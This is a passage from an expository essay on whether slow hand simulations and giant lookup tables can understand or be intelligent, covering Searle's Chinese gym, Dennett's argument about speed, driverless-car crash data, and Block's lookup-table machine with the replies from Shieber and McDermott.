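Searle had considered a similar case in 1980, in which a program imitates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaced the rulebook with a system of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse, and a man who looks up which valves to turn. When the man has turned the right valves, the Chinese answer comes out of the pipes. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand, and added that the man could in principle imagine the pipes and do all the work in his head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this example depends mostly on the feeling that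 waterworks don't understand anything, which recalls Leibniz's mill, and less on what the man knows, since he is only operating valves.

Churchland and Churchland agreed that the Chinese Room does not understand, but thought networks were a different kind of machine. They saw a network as a device that turns one list of numbers into another, and training can make it do so even when nobody can write down the rule. Manipulating symbols by rule is one skill that a network may or may not learn. They therefore held that Searle's argument would not apply to networks even if it worked against rule-following programs.

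Searle responded with the Chinese gym, a hall full of people who speak only English and do the work of a network's nodes and connections. Copeland suggests that the players could hand each other green tokens for connections that raise a neighbour's activity and red ones for connections that lower it, with the number of tokens representing the weight. During training, a trainer would shout instructions and the players would change their lists of how many tokens to pass to whom. None of the players learns Chinese, and Searle concluded that the gym as a whole doesn't either.

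The Churchlands replied, as Golovin does in Dneprov's story, that no single neuron understands English although a whole brain does. They also objected that the gym was far too small. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with over a thousand connections each, so simulating it with one person per connection would take at least 10^14 people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. The Churchlands would expect such a crowd to think if it faithfully reproduced the brain's pathways. With one person per weight, a gym for Mistral Large 4 would need a trillion people, about 125 times the world's population. The notebook model's 160 players would fit in a real gym, but nobody would expect them to understand much.

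Searle allowed that a big enough gym might have mental features that its members lack, but said that this would have "nothing to do with computation". One person can do in sequence any calculation that a crowd does in parallel. Searle argued that if doing the calculation doesn't make that person understand Chinese, it can't make the crowd understand it either.

Searle was right that using a network does not avoid the problem, at least for today's language models, which a clerk could run one operation at a time. Copeland argues that if a network is a physical device with its own way of working, a person who calculates its behaviour is only simulating it, and Searle himself had warned that a simulation may lack what the original has. This argument could apply to a brain, or to an electronic device built to work like one, such as the artificial retina that the Churchlands describe, but not to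 a language model, which is already a program. However, Copeland's objection to reasoning from part to whole applies to the gym as much as to the room. Whether one person or a trillion carry out the steps, their ignorance of Chinese does not settle whether the whole process understands it.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand, when a simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. He later added that nobody could digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion. These examples show only that simulating a process doesn't always reproduce it.

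To count as adding, a process has to produce the right total from the numbers it receives, and a faithful simulation of an adding machine does that. If the simulated machine works out 17 + 25, the program gets 42, the actual sum. A simulated storm is different because a storm consists of wind and water, and a weather model contains neither. Games and proofs are like addition in this respect. Glennie's win over Turing's paper program was a real win at chess, and a proof a clerk finds on paper is a real proof.

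Searle insisted that the distinction between simulating and duplicating a mental state matters as much for thinking about arithmetic as for feeling angst. In his 1980 example, a computer correctly prints "4" in answer to "2 plus 2" but has no idea that the symbol means four. Searle accepted that his desk adding machine had "calculating capacities" but denied that it had intentionality, the philosophers' term for being about something. An accountant could use the machine's totals even under the stricter view described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, according to which a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation.

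Whether a hand simulation understands anything depends on what we mean by understanding. If we mean competence, a simulation that answers new questions correctly has it. A simulation can also plan, in the sense of comparing courses of action. A program that works out the likely results of two moves and picks the better one has compared them, even if a clerk did the arithmetic. But a simulation might not produce conscious experience, just as a simulated storm produces no rain. Searle thought that mental states depend on the biology of the brain much as photosynthesis depends on the biology of plants. The storm example cannot establish this, because it counts against a conscious program only if experience depends on the material, as wetness does.

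### What would follow if Searle were right

If the Chinese Room argument is sound, it most strongly supports the conclusion that a network lacks the kind of understanding that involves experience. Even that conclusion would require showing that the hardware adds nothing relevant, because a network in a data centre is a physical object as well as a program. Searle thought it logically possible for a computer to give off consciousness as it gives off heat, but he considered the idea scientifically "out of the question".

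Searle's Chinese room argument cannot show that a network lacks impressive abilities, because its premise is that the room answers as well as a native speaker. If the answers were bad, the argument would not threaten strong AI. Searle wrote that a system could have "human capacities in some realm without having any intentionality at all".

Whether Searle's argument rules out plans and goals depends on how they are defined. If a plan must be a conscious intention, the argument would show that running a program is not enough to have one. But it gives no reason to deny that the program compares courses of action or steers towards an outcome. Native speakers can work out the quickest way to visit five shops, and the room's program would have to do so equally well for its answers to pass as theirs.

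The argument also would not show that a network is harmless. In one variation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle's room is inside a giant robot, which smashes much of Tokyo while he follows his instructions without knowing what is happening. The entry uses the example to argue that Searle is not the one acting. If Searle could work through the rulebook fast enough to keep the robot moving, the damage would be the same whether or not anything in the robot understood what it was doing.

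## Whether speed is part of intelligence

The person inside Searle's giant robot would have to work very fast to smash much of Tokyo. According to premise 3, speed makes no difference to whether a process understands, plans or has goals. Dennett (1987) argued in *Fast Thinking* that speed matters a great deal because an intelligent creature has to keep up with the world around it.

### Dennett's two machines

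Dennett thought that people who agreed with Searle might be confusing two claims, which he labelled S and D.

- S: No computer program by itself could ever be enough to produce mental states that are about something, as the human brain does.
- D: Nobody could program an electronic digital computer to control the swift, intelligent activity of a normal person, as the human brain does.

S is Searle's view, which Dennett considered incoherent. D is about behaviour, so people could test it by building computers and watching what they do. Dennett wasn't convinced that D was true, but he thought it would be foolish to bet against it.

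Dennett's case for D begins with *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. On a flat surface, nobody can wire five things to one another without at least two wires crossing. A flat brain could still have as many connections as a three-dimensional one if signals took turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights, but it would be slower. Dennett thought that a computer that does one thing at a time is slower than the brain for a similar reason, since the brain works along millions of channels at once. Even a parallel computer might be too slow if the molecules inside each neuron do some of the computing, because its chips would have to match the speed of parts much smaller than their own. Dennett admitted that this last step was speculative and probably wrong.

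Dennett then imagined two machines running the same program, one about a million times slower and perhaps made of beer cans and string. In one sense they have the same capabilities, since both "compute the same function". But only the fast machine can guide a body through the real world. Dennett wrote that we could therefore call the fast machine "literally a mind" and refuse to call the slow one a mind.

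Dennett meant speed relative to the environment. He did not think that a mind appears above some critical speed. If everything that mattered to a creature happened a hundred times more slowly, it could think a hundred times more slowly and lose nothing. That creature would be helpless in our world. Slowing the world down would therefore help the creature as much as speeding up its parts.

Dennett's example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1980s plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. He imagined a supporter insisting that programmers could write the control software, although it would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept a missile. Such software would be useless for defence even if it calculated every missile's path correctly.

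This example is convincing because interception has a deadline. Dennett's step from controlling a body to having a mind is harder to accept. If having a mind depends on the pace of the surroundings, a robot could stop having one by moving from an empty car park into a busy street, even if nothing inside it changed. The robot could reasonably be said to lose practical intelligence, the ability to cope with a particular environment, but it would be strange to say that it had stopped understanding English.

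Dennett answered that minds are for coping. He thought the powers that matter are those needed to guide a body through life, including seeing, acting, talking and deciding. Searle wrote to him that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant", since a robot could have them all and experience nothing. Their dispute about speed therefore came from their different views of what a mind is.

### A thousand years between steps

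In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) imagined a computer that takes one step every 1,000 years and spends the other 999 years in pieces, scattered far apart. The delays and scattering would not change the program it runs. If running a certain program is enough to produce a toothache, this machine would have the toothache too when it ran that program, over a process lasting billions of years. Maudlin called this "exceedingly odd" but saw no way to turn the oddness into a rational objection.

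In his paper, Maudlin attacks the idea that programs produce experiences. He bases the attack on a different imaginary machine, whose idle parts seem to make the difference between having an experience and having none. An argument from slowness would have helped his case, but he rejected it.

Maudlin and Dennett were mostly answering different questions, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Maudlin as disagreeing with Dennett. Maudlin's passage is about consciousness and does not mention Dennett's argument, so he could agree that the thousand-year machine would be useless at catching a ball.

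Another of Maudlin's examples helps to explain why both could be right. A mousetrap can be made from many materials, but it has to hold a mouse, so a weak photon can't be one. The description of a program includes no such physical job, and therefore sets no minimum speed. Maudlin did not apply the example to slowness, but a trap that took a thousand years to close would not catch a mouse, even if every part moved in the right order. Driving a car also has to be done fast enough, while adding two numbers can be done at any speed.

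The encyclopedia entry also gives an argument about understanding, based on a hypothetical meeting with extraterrestrials who process information a thousand times faster than we do. To them, a five-second reply from us would feel like 83 minutes. They might find us very tedious, but our slowness would not show that we fail to understand our own languages.

Dennett could accept this example, because people are fast enough for the world they live in. A better test would be someone who is slow by the standards of their own surroundings. Dennett mentions patients with Parkinson's disease whose brains, according to some researchers, may be terribly slowed down but otherwise normal. He points out that the condition is just as disabling if it is only a change of pace. But suppose a patient took an hour to answer each question about a newspaper article and got every answer right. That patient would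 have understood the article, although they might be unable to cross a road safely. This is a strong reason to think that understanding, as competence, requires no general minimum speed.

### Whether slowness misleads people

Speed could matter in a third way, by changing how a process looks to an observer. Churchland and Churchland suggested this with the Luminous Room, a parody of Searle's argument set in the 1860s, soon after James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

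In the parody, a critic of Maxwell stands in a dark room and moves a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, this sends out electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark. The critic then argues as follows.

- Axiom 1: electric and magnetic effects are only forces.
- Axiom 2: what makes something light is its luminance.
- Axiom 3: luminance takes more than forces.
- Conclusion: light can't consist of electricity and magnetism alone.

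The argument has the same form as Searle's, with forces in place of syntax and luminance in place of meaning, and its conclusion is false. The critic moves the magnet about 10^15 times too slowly, which is within a factor of ten of the difference in speed between a clerk and a chip. At one oscillation a second, each wave would be 300,000 kilometres long, while the wavelengths of visible light are shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre. Maxwell could correctly reply that the room is full of luminance too feeble to notice, but the Churchlands expected that an audience at the time would have laughed at him.

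The Churchlands used the parody to show that axiom 3 in Searle's argument may seem obvious and still be false. They denied that the Chinese Room understands Chinese, and did not intend the parody to show otherwise. By their account, Searle answered complaints about the room's absurd slowness by saying that a slow thinker should still be a real thinker.

The psychologist Steven Pinker put more weight on speed. In a passage from *How the Mind Works* (1997) that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says the magnet example slows the waves until people no longer see them as light, which tempts us to conclude that fast waves can't be light either. He argues that Searle likewise slowed mental computations until people no longer think of them as understanding, because understanding is usually much faster.

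Pinker's comparison leaves it unclear whether the slow process understands. If "light" means electromagnetic waves of any frequency, the magnet gives off light that nobody can see. The clerk's arithmetic might likewise be understanding that nobody recognises, which would make premise 2 false. But if "light" means only what people can see, the fast waves are light and the slow ones aren't. The clerk's work might then lack an understanding that the fast computer has, which would make premise 3 false. The argument from hand simulation fails either way, provided that understanding resembles light.

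Searle rejected the Churchlands' analogy between light and computation. He argued that physicists explain light by the physical effects of electromagnetic waves, and further research could reveal more of these effects. Zeros and ones, considered only as symbols, have no effects except to determine the program's next step, so there is nothing more to discover about them. The Churchlands could reply that a running computer has physical effects too, but Searle thought that supporters of strong AI couldn't appeal to those.

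A program's speed depends on the physical machine running it, so anyone who thinks that speed turns computation into understanding has given up the claim that the program alone is enough. Dennett accepted this, writing that the right program isn't sufficient unless it also runs at the right speed for its inputs and outputs. But Searle's reply doesn't make our intuitions about very slow processes more reliable, and premise 2 depends on those intuitions if understanding means experience.

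Experiments suggest that speed affects how much mind people see in things. In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007), 63 students watched films of robots, moving shapes and plastic action figures. Each student saw three films in slow motion, three at roughly human speed and three sped up, and rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent the figures seemed. Ratings tended to be highest at human speed. In another experiment, the researchers changed how fast a purple blob seemed to move by altering the speed of cartoon people in the background, and found the same bias. This suggests that people use human movement as the standard.

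The slowest films ran at about a fourteenth of normal speed, but a hand simulation is far slower than that. The students also judged movements rather than answers to questions. In *Timescale Halo* (2014), Hernandez, Preston and Hepler interpreted the bias differently. They found that observers gave people walking at an average speed more credit for good mental traits and less blame for bad ones than they gave slow or fast walkers. Observers may have a better general impression of anyone who moves at a normal speed. On either interpretation, speed can change people's judgments when the behaviour is otherwise the same, so the feeling that a pile of paper couldn't understand anything deserves less trust, though it may still be right.

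### Abilities with and without a deadline

The disagreement over ability is easier to settle, because we can work out when a slow machine keeps a time-limited capability and when it loses it. Suppose a fast machine needs time t for a task, its twin is k times slower, and the deadline is T. If neither makes mistakes, the twin succeeds whenever

k × t ≤ T.

The twin can do everything the fast machine can if there is no deadline, but it can meet a deadline only if the time allowed is at least k times what the fast machine needs. The table applies this to Dennett's pair, for which k is a million. The times for the fast machine are illustrative.

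| Task | Fast machine | Slow twin | Can the slow twin do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | 1 hour | 114 years | Yes, if there is no deadline |
| Choosing a chess move | 5 milliseconds | 83 minutes | By post, but not on an ordinary chess clock |
| Replying in a conversation | 5 seconds | 58 days | By letter, but not face to face |
| Braking for a pedestrian | 0.1 seconds | 28 hours | No |

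The slow twin's proof would be as good as the fast machine's. A reader might want it within a lifetime, but that deadline isn't part of the mathematics. One clerk would need more than a trillion years, about 80 times the age of the universe, to do an hour of a modern chip's work, so the clerk could finish the proof only in the sense that finishing it is logically possible.

In chess, the rules of the competition set the deadline. Turing's program takes less than five milliseconds a move on a computer and about twenty minutes by hand. If each player had two hours for the first forty moves, Turing would run out of time after six, so his program would have to win by then. The computer could play all 29 moves of the game against Glennie in less than a sixth of a second. But in correspondence chess, where players may have days for each move, Turing could easily keep up by hand, using the same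 rules for choosing moves.

Many chess programs also check the clock to decide how far ahead to look. If the slow twin used an ordinary clock, it would have to stop after examining very few positions, so it would carry out different steps from the fast machine and might choose worse moves. To keep the steps the same, we would have to slow the twin's clock by the same factor, and the twin would then exceed the real time limit without detecting it. So slowness can make a machine late or make its answers worse, depending on how the program handles time.

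Conversation has a looser deadline. People once waited months for letters from abroad, and nobody took the delay to mean that the writer didn't understand the language. A reply after 58 days could still be a good answer to a question about grammar or a novel, but it would be useless to someone who had asked what to do about smoke in the kitchen. The slow twin can therefore show competence in the language without being able to hold an ordinary conversation. The delay alone is no reason to say that the fast machine has an experience of understanding and the twin doesn't.

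Driving requires quick decisions. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. In the 28 hours the slow twin would need to decide to brake, the car would cover 1,400 kilometres if nothing stopped it. The decision might be right for the street conditions when the twin began, but it would come too late. A twin only ten times slower would respond after one second, when the car had travelled 14 metres, so it might cope in some situations and not in others.

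The slow twin could drive on an empty track if it drove a million times slower, at 5 centimetres an hour. At that speed it would have time to steer round a parked car, but it couldn't avoid a child running across the track, because the child would not slow down too. This is what Dennett meant by speed relative to the environment.

The same example shows that premise 3 works better for plans than for goals. The slow twin can plan a route by comparing several before it sets off, even if the best one closes before it finishes comparing them. But pursuing a goal also means getting round obstacles on the way. The twin tends to reach its destination on the empty track but not in traffic, where it can't change course in time. So whether a machine steers towards an outcome may depend on how quickly the obstacles move, and doing the same steps faster can make a difference.

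### Dennett's bet

Based on proposition D, Dennett said that if he ever saw something moving about in the world with the real-time cleverness of C-3PO, the talking robot in *Star Wars*, he would bet a considerable sum that an organic brain was controlling it, "locally or remotely". Driverless cars now provide a way to check this. C-3PO can also hold a conversation and walk, but city driving is a good test of the speed that Dennett thought computers might lack, because a driver has to notice other people, predict where they will go and act before they get there.

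Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published an analysis of more than 270 million miles driven through June 2026. The company describes all the miles as fully autonomous, which matters because Dennett's bet also covers remote control by a person. Its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%.

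Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, a reduction of 55. That implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the exact percentage could change a good deal as the cars drive further. The distances also vary between cities, from 92 million miles in Phoenix to less than 9 million in Atlanta.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but researchers outside the company have also found a large difference. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 through 2024. The institute found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four markets, although in Austin their crash rate was higher than that of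 human drivers.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that Waymo's data comes only from urban roads mapped in advance. A human driver can manage in a city without a detailed map, so the data doesn't show that computers can drive anywhere a person can. Still, Waymo's computers control fast, complicated behaviour among people who aren't following a script, which is strong evidence against Dennett's bet as far as driving is concerned and makes the more general claim in D much less likely.

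The hardware has also improved more than Dennett's sources expected. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. Sejnowski suspected that existing electronic technology would never reach that speed and optical computers might be needed. A single electronic chip now performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. An operation on a chip may not be equivalent to one in the brain, and Dennett warned that the estimate could be far too low, but driverless cars now work without optical or organic computers.

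None of this weakens Dennett's argument about the two machines. If a clerk worked through a driverless car's program by hand, he would eventually write down the right instruction to brake, but long after the car had crashed. The success of driverless cars shows that electronic computers can be fast enough for traffic, but driving still requires that speed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Thagard claimed that driverless cars have refuted the Chinese Room argument. But Dennett reports that Searle often allowed that a device made of silicon chips might reproduce a brain's behaviour in real time, and still doubted that this would give it a mind. Thagard's conclusion would follow if Searle had instead denied that a computer could control a car. The crash figures are therefore evidence about D, but they leave S as disputed as before.

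## Giant lookup tables and whether the mechanism matters

Philosophers disagree about whether behaviour is enough to show that something thinks. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test that relies on behaviour alone. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. One objection is that a machine could pass by looking up every reply in a table that somebody had filled in beforehand.

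In 1956, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, objected that a machine could in principle hold a ready-made reply to every input it might ever receive (quoted in Shieber 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*). They thought such a machine would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but not the ordinary idea of it.

### Block's machine

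The philosopher Ned Block turned this remark into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. If psychologism is true, one system could be fully intelligent and another not intelligent at all, even if both would behave identically whatever anyone said to them. By "intelligent" Block means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else.

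Before attacking the behaviourist view, Block tries to improve it. Turing's test depends on a judge, and judges can be gullible. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program might reply with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore leaves out the judge and considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. He chooses the word "capacity" because a paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, could still reply sensibly in other circumstances.

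The lookup machine is Block's counterexample. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team that lists all of these conversations in which one party's remarks are sensible. To keep the answers consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

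In a second version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree. They write one answer to each possible opening remark, then one answer to each possible reply, and so on until the tree covers an hour of conversation. In an example from McDermott (2013), *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the judge types "It's so sunny today" and the machine answers "Gee, the forecast was for rain." If the judge then types "Yes, I lied", the machine answers "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" If the judge types anything else, the machine follows a different branch.

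Block concludes that this machine can answer any remark sensibly but has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies that somebody else thought of. But the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question, whereas Block's programmers finish their work before the judge begins. The machine therefore has a real capacity to reply, which the radio lacks, but Block thinks this capacity is not enough for intelligence.

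Block extends the argument from typed conversation, the simplest case, to robots. He argues that eyes and ears can register only a finite number of differences, so programmers could in principle list every series of sights and sounds a person might encounter in a given period. A table matching each series to suitable movements could then control a robot that acted as intelligently as a person in every situation.

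Block argues that psychologism allows for intelligent beings whose minds are very different from ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work on very different principles. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out at least one way of producing intelligent behaviour as genuine intelligence, but leaves open how many others should be ruled out.

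### Block's replies to objections

Block argues that a machine can have intelligence of its own, although critics could say of any intelligent machine that its intelligence is really that of its programmers. Programmers might give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, which it then uses to make a clever pun that nobody had thought of. That wit is the machine's own, just as people's intelligence is their own even if they owe it to their parents. But if the lookup machine types a pun, one of its programmers thought of it and stored it for that exact point in that exact conversation.

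Another objection is that Block has simply redefined "intelligent" to include what happens inside. Block replies with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies the first grandmaster's move in his game against the second, then copies the second's reply in his game against the first. Once we know this, we stop treating the games as evidence of his skill. So intelligence, in the ordinary sense, already depends partly on how a performance is produced.

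Block says in a footnote that the table is unintelligent because its own processing is so elementary, not because it copies its programmers. The same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy. Pruss (2024) also leaves out the programmers, arguing that if there is a fact about what a woman called Alice would answer at every point in every possible conversation of reasonable length, then a machine that lists those answers is possible, even if nobody could find out what they are.

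Block admits that he can't say exactly what richer processing would involve, though he suspects it has something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He thinks he doesn't need to say, just as people could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if they had no better definition.

Some critics object that the machine works only because the test has a time limit, since a one-hour table contains no replies for the second hour. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. A critic might answer that people could go on indefinitely if they never got bored, forgot things or died. Block accepts that this may be true, but says that explaining it would require describing the mechanisms people use to produce language, which would concede that the mechanism matters.

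The most obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block starts from an estimate that English has 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and arbitrarily supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in every possible case, including those that the laws of physics rule out. A commenter posting as NedBlock (2010) in an online discussion agreed that the machine is impossible and added that "the point is a conceptual one".

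In the 1981 paper, however, Block doesn't entirely rule out building the machine. He suggests that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so the tapes could fit inside a human head. He also proposes limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or combining a smaller set of conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. Most people would get bored and stop paying attention during a long test, so the machine could match them without being perfect.

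Dennett raised the last major objection at a conference in 1978, which was that the table grows exponentially because each extra remark multiplies the number of conversations it must hold. He therefore favoured amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to reply sensibly without such exponential growth. Block answers that this amendment constrains what happens inside the machine, so anyone who accepts it has accepted psychologism.

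Block also finds the amendment ambiguous. If it means only that the machine must delay the explosion until the test ends, some version of the table might qualify. If the machine must avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail, because our own mental processes may also be exponential but manageable for problems of ordinary size. Whether a table could qualify under the first reading depends on how long a real one could last.

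### How long a table could keep talking

Shieber, a computer scientist, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, and therefore that passing Turing's test does not logically guarantee intelligence. He asks how long a conversation a lookup table could handle if it had to obey the laws of physics. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) refines a calculation he first published in 2007.

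People speak at about 200 words a minute, and a word of English carries about five bits of information, so a conversation produces about 16.7 bits a second. Each bit doubles the number of possible conversations. After t seconds there are 2^(16.7t) of them, and a table needs at least one bit of storage for each. A store of N bits can therefore last for at most

t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds.

For N, Shieber starts with an upper limit on storage. He assumes the machine can fit one bit into every cube with sides of about 10^−35 metres, because storing anything in a smaller space would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. He then fills the universe with these bits, taking its radius as half the distance that light has travelled since the Big Bang. This gives about 5 × 10^183 bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 610, and 610 divided by 16.7 is 36.6 seconds.

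But a machine that size couldn't look up its answers in time. No signal travels faster than light, so during a 36.6-second test the machine could use only the part of its storage within 36.6 light-seconds. That part would be enough for 27.2 seconds of conversation. Repeating the calculation with a radius of 27.2 light-seconds gives 27.1 seconds, and after that the result hardly changes. Shieber notes that accounting for communication time removes the need to assume anything about the age of the universe.

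Research on quantum gravity suggests a stricter limit, because the information a region can hold depends on its surface area rather than its volume. The table gives Shieber's results for this limit and for several smaller stores.

| Store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| Whole universe, ignoring communication time | 36.6 seconds |
| Close enough for answers to arrive in time | 27.1 seconds |
| Close enough, with the surface-area limit | 18 seconds |
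| Size of the Earth, one bit per smallest volume | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius, one bit per smallest volume | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

In his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber sums up the result as a test of "no more than a few seconds", which he does not consider a Turing test.

The exact assumptions make little difference because the length of conversation a lookup table can cover depends on the logarithm of its storage. Doubling the storage adds one bit, or 0.06 seconds of conversation. In his earlier paper, Shieber supposed that the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, about a thousand orders of magnitude more than his estimate, and the lookup table still ran out after about 800 words, or four minutes of speech. At a typing speed of 40 words a minute, which is slower than speech,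 the last store listed in the table would still run out after 28 seconds. The surface-area limit would apply even if matter were infinitely divisible.

These numbers are for a table that covers every conversation, but a judge sees only a few, and a machine might have stored only those. Shieber therefore adds an argument about sampling. If most darts thrown at random at a painted board land on red, most of the board is probably red. Similarly, a judge who tries enough random conversations can estimate how the machine would do in the rest.

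If a machine can reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it does so in at least three-quarters of k randomly chosen ones is less than e^(−k/16). This is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A machine that does this well can almost certainly reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. Storing half of them instead of all would shrink the table only as much as shortening each conversation by one bit, or 0.06 seconds, which is too little to make the table feasible. The machine must therefore be working out at least some of its replies or getting them from something that does.

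The weakest part of the argument is that judges do not choose their questions at random from everything anyone could say. If most people ask about the weather, their jobs and their families, a fairly small store of replies could do well for longer than 27 seconds. Shieber himself warns about demonstrations in which the questioner sticks to topics the machine handles well. He also gives a six-line program that passes two tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, as Jones did with the grandmasters. His calculation rules out a complete table, but a judge still has to ask surprising questions and make sure nobody is helping the machine.

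### Whether the table could be a mind in another form

McDermott, also a computer scientist, questions Block's verdict on the table itself. He first insists that the table be complete, without the tricks Block suggests for shrinking it. A program that shortens the table by remembering names or recognising topics is beginning to do what artificial intelligence researchers try to make computers do, and is no longer obviously trivial.

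A complete table is even larger than Block thought. A judge who may type 500 characters at a time, using the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard, has 95^500 possible remarks, or about 7 × 10^988. Most are gibberish, and allowing mainly the 10,000 most common words, as McDermott does, leaves about 3 × 10^367. With 50 exchanges in an hour, the tree has more than 10^17,500 branching points. Shieber's figures give a similar result, with about 10^18,000 possible conversations in an hour of speech at 16.7 bits a second.

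McDermott next rules out a table made by people, or tiny creatures, who act out every possible conversation in advance. It would be cheating for an actor to secretly type Aunt Bertha's answers during the test. It would still be cheating if a crowd of actors prepared answers to everything the judge might say next, or to every possible pair of remarks. McDermott sees no point at which preparing further ahead stops being cheating. He concludes that even if the actors had recorded the whole hour beforehand, the judge would be talking to them after a delay.

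McDermott proposes deriving the table from a program instead. Suppose psychologists had a program that accurately modelled Aunt Bertha's thinking, perhaps leaving out conscious experience. Programmers routinely use software called a compiler to rewrite programs so that they run faster, often by doing some calculations in advance. If memory were unlimited, a compiler could prepare a separate branch of the Aunt Bertha program for every remark the judge might type, and then for every remark that might follow. Each step would leave the program's behaviour unchanged. After enough steps, only a list of conversations and replies would remain, which is Block's table. McDermott asks at what point the program would have stopped being intelligent, and finds no plausible answer.

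The notebook model, *Pen & Paper LM 160*, is small enough for someone to make its lookup table by hand. It has 12 labels and uses only the last two to predict the next, so there are only 144 possible inputs. At about 17 minutes each, a person could work out all the answers in 41 hours and write them in a table. Anyone who then looked up the next label would get the same answer as someone who did the arithmetic.

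This example also shows the flaw in McDermott's argument. The person does all the calculations during the 41 hours, and none afterwards. A compiler that turned the Aunt Bertha program into a table would likewise have to carry out the program's steps for every possible conversation to find out what to write down. If those steps amount to thinking, the thinking happens while the compiler builds the table. McDermott says that his compiler is mindless, but it has to run the program he assumes is intelligent. His own rule about actors implies that the credit for a recorded answer belongs to whoever worked it out, and he gives no good reason to treat a program differently.

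The lack of a sharp boundary also does not show that the first and last versions are alike. A film can fade from colour to black and white without a single frame where the colour disappears. Similarly, each version of a program could do a little less calculation than the one before, until the last did none.

McDermott makes a better point when he argues that people dismiss the table because they picture a clerk looking things up, and then judge the whole machine by what the clerk understands. Defenders of the systems reply make the same complaint about Searle. But Block's argument doesn't depend on the clerk, because the whole machine consists of stored replies and a procedure for finding them, and neither part works out what a good reply would be.

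McDermott also observes that any program that runs for a limited time goes through a finite number of states, so an engineer could draw it as a tree like Block's. The tree would not show how the program gets from one state to the next. The program might look up each reply, or work it out from what it knows about Aunt Bertha. McDermott's observation is true, but it supports psychologism, because two machines could share the same tree and still differ in the way Block thinks is important.

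### Answers that come before the questions

Other critics agree with Block that the table is unintelligent but disagree about why. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the fault lies in the table's linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If so, the table is not a counterexample to the view that intelligence consists in behaving in the right way.

For this to work, the table has to behave differently from an intelligent speaker somewhere, and it does so outside the hour of the test. A table in the form of a tree gives every judge the same replies to the same remarks, so two judges who compared notes might notice. It also has no replies for after the hour ends, and it keeps no memory of the conversation. These are good reasons to deny that the table is a full substitute for Aunt Bertha. But suppose that Aunt Bertha herself lost her memory every evening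 and died after the test. She would still have been thinking during that hour, while the table would have been looking up answers, so the differences in behaviour don't seem to explain the whole difference between them.

Savova and Peshkin (2007), in *Is the Turing Test Good Enough?*, argue that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. They consider it a fallacy to judge intelligence without regard to the resources a machine would need. They also object that a giant lookup table's answers are fixed in advance while the world keeps changing. A table finished last year can't contain a sensible opinion about this morning's news.

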